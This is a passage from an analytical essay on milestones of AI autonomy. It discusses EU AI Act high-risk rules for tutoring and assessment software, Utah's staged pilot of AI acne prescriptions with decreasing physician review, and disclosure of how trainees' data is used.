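The controller at Yokkaichi does well on this table, but it adjusts only two valves. The answers therefore need a description of how much of the job the system does, including whether it handles emergencies.

Tutors earn little or no credit on published measures of AI ability. The SAE scale for road vehicles has no level for teaching, so an app that coached a learner driver would leave the car at level 0, however much driving knowledge the app contained. Gao and colleagues' definition of autonomy does not apply to a tutor either, because the student does the task.

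AI developers' safety frameworks set out which abilities would require extra precautions. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework cover abilities that could cause severe harm, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Neither uses tutoring human operators as a threshold.

### How the EU classifies AI tutors

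The European Union's AI Act classifies software that trains or assesses people as high-risk for certain uses. Companies may sell software for these uses, but they must show that it works accurately and that they have dealt with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

Annex III of the Act covers four uses in education and vocational training, reproduced in Media and Learning (2026): deciding who gets a place, evaluating what people have learned, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. A separate part covers employment, including decisions about promotion or dismissal and the monitoring of workers' performance.

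Many tutors fall outside these categories. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish summative evaluation, which counts towards a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which helps a student improve. Under the draft, software that grades a final examination is high-risk, but a tutor that only gives feedback or adjusts the difficulty of exercises is not.

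The Act also mentions evaluations "used to steer the learning process", and a tutor steers that process when it picks the next exercise. However, the Commission counts only evaluations that contribute to a final decision. A personalised tutor can still become high-risk if a teacher uses its progress reports to set grades.

Under the draft, an AI system that assesses a training course for people already in work is high-risk if the result affects promotion, pay or keeping the job. It is not high-risk if the course is voluntary and only the employee sees the feedback. Regular monitoring of performance is high-risk even when it has no effect on pay or hours. Call-scoring software that reports to supervisors would therefore probably be high-risk, while an assistant that shows suggestions only to the worker probably would not, unless its purpose was to press people to work faster.

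A small change in how a tutor is used can determine whether the high-risk rules apply to it. ICEMS would probably fall outside them if it coached surgical trainees in private, but it would come under them if a hospital counted its score towards a qualification, even though the software would be no better at removing a tumour.

The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page explains that such systems can discriminate and can shape a person's career and ability to earn a living. The classification is based on this possible harm to the trainee, and is not a judgement about whether the software could replace that trainee.

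A machine that does the job itself may instead come under the Act as a safety component of a regulated product. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Annex III rules apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, after the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the original date of 2 August 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Commission's draft guidelines are not binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

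### Utah's acne prescriptions

A milestone could instead mark the point at which a person stops checking the machine's work. Utah has built a pilot scheme around such points. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 5 October) that the state had approved Nolla Health's software to write first prescriptions for acne.

Patients answer questions about their health and photograph their face, and the software proposes a treatment. The pilot covers adults with mild to moderate acne and treatments applied to the skin. More serious cases go to a clinician. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes how the checks decrease:

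| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians separately approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician |

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third cannot begin before 28 December 2026. To advance, the company must meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. It also needs the state's written approval.

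The move from stage 1 to stage 2 is a much better milestone than the launch of a tutor. It has a date, somebody has to take responsibility for it, and it changes who makes the decision. In stage 1, a bad prescription reaches a patient only if two physicians fail to stop it, whereas in stage 2 the patient may have used the medicine for several days before anyone reviews the prescription.

Meeting the targets would be only limited evidence that the software performs well. If it agreed with physicians in 95 of 100 cases, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. If none of 100 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could plausibly still be as high as 3%, or 0.6% if none of 500 did. Acne creams seldom cause serious harm, so even mediocre software might meet the adverse-event target.

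Physicians may also be more likely to agree with the software when they see its proposal before deciding on a treatment. Doctors reading scans sometimes follow an AI's wrong suggestion, and the same could happen here. Asking some physicians to choose a treatment without seeing the proposal would be a harder test. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL, a Utah news outlet, that Nolla had tested the software beforehand on more than 10,000 cases (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

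Removing a check depends on a regulator's willingness as well as the machine's ability. Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI policy office, told KSL that the state wanted to learn whether such a business could be beneficial, and mentioned long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers. A state with plenty of dermatologists might have refused the same software. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months from the launch and states that it does not endorse the technology.

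The agreement also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape legal responsibility for harm caused by the software's output. The company, rather than a physician who never saw the patient, would be liable for a mistake.

Utah has now relaxed its rules twice. In December 2025 it began letting software from another company, Doctronic, renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, but a human doctor still had to write the first one (Axios, *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). The checks on Doctronic also decreased in stages, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards (Stanford Health Policy, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). Utah moved from renewals to first prescriptions in ten months, though with a different company and for a much narrower range of drugs.

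Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said of the renewals that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that Bressman and other experts do not necessarily oppose AI prescribing but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. The acne pilot's published targets cover far less than a medical education, but the AI also does a much narrower job than a doctor. Even in stage 3, the automated system has a clinician on call at all hours.

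Some of the seven cases have the same kind of milestone. At Yokkaichi it was the day the policy began moving the valves directly, and in a call centre it is the day the software sends a reply without a click. The X-62A still carries a safety pilot and has not reached an equivalent point. These events are more reliable milestones than the launch of a tutor, but they come later and so give less warning.

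### Would disclosure give better warning?

Companies could give earlier warning by disclosing any use of trainees' data other than teaching those trainees, especially any plan to use recordings of them to train a policy for the same job. At present, outsiders often have to guess, as they do with the customer conversations behind Cresta's automated agent.

Such a disclosure would be rare but informative. To continue the invented example, suppose that companies disclosed this use in 3 of the 10 jobs that become autonomous and in 3 of the other 90. A disclosure would raise the forecast from 10% to 50%. No disclosure would lower it only to about 7%, because 7 of the 10 jobs would become autonomous without one. Developers may rely on physics, written rules, purpose-made demonstrations or a general model instead, and developers of military systems may disclose nothing.

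A useful notice would specify which recordings the company is using, what kind of system it is training, and whether that system will advise people or act in their place. If lawyers instead added "we may use your data to improve our products" to nearly every contract, covering 9 of the 10 jobs and 72 of the other 90, the presence of that sentence would raise the forecast only to 11%.

Disclosure would help the trainees even if it did not help forecasters. A surgeon or pilot who knew about the second use could refuse, or ask for payment as the pilots' unions have. Regulators can write data terms into a trial scheme, as the Utah agreement shows. Under it, Nolla may not sell, lease or license patients' data, and may share it only for listed purposes, such as filling a prescription or an outside audit. Those terms protect patients, but a similar contract could cover the people whose work a system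 records.

A notice given only at enrolment would not cover uses that nobody had thought of by then, such as estimating the instruments' movements from Intuitive's training videos. Companies would therefore have to update the notice before each new use, in time for the people in the recordings to object.
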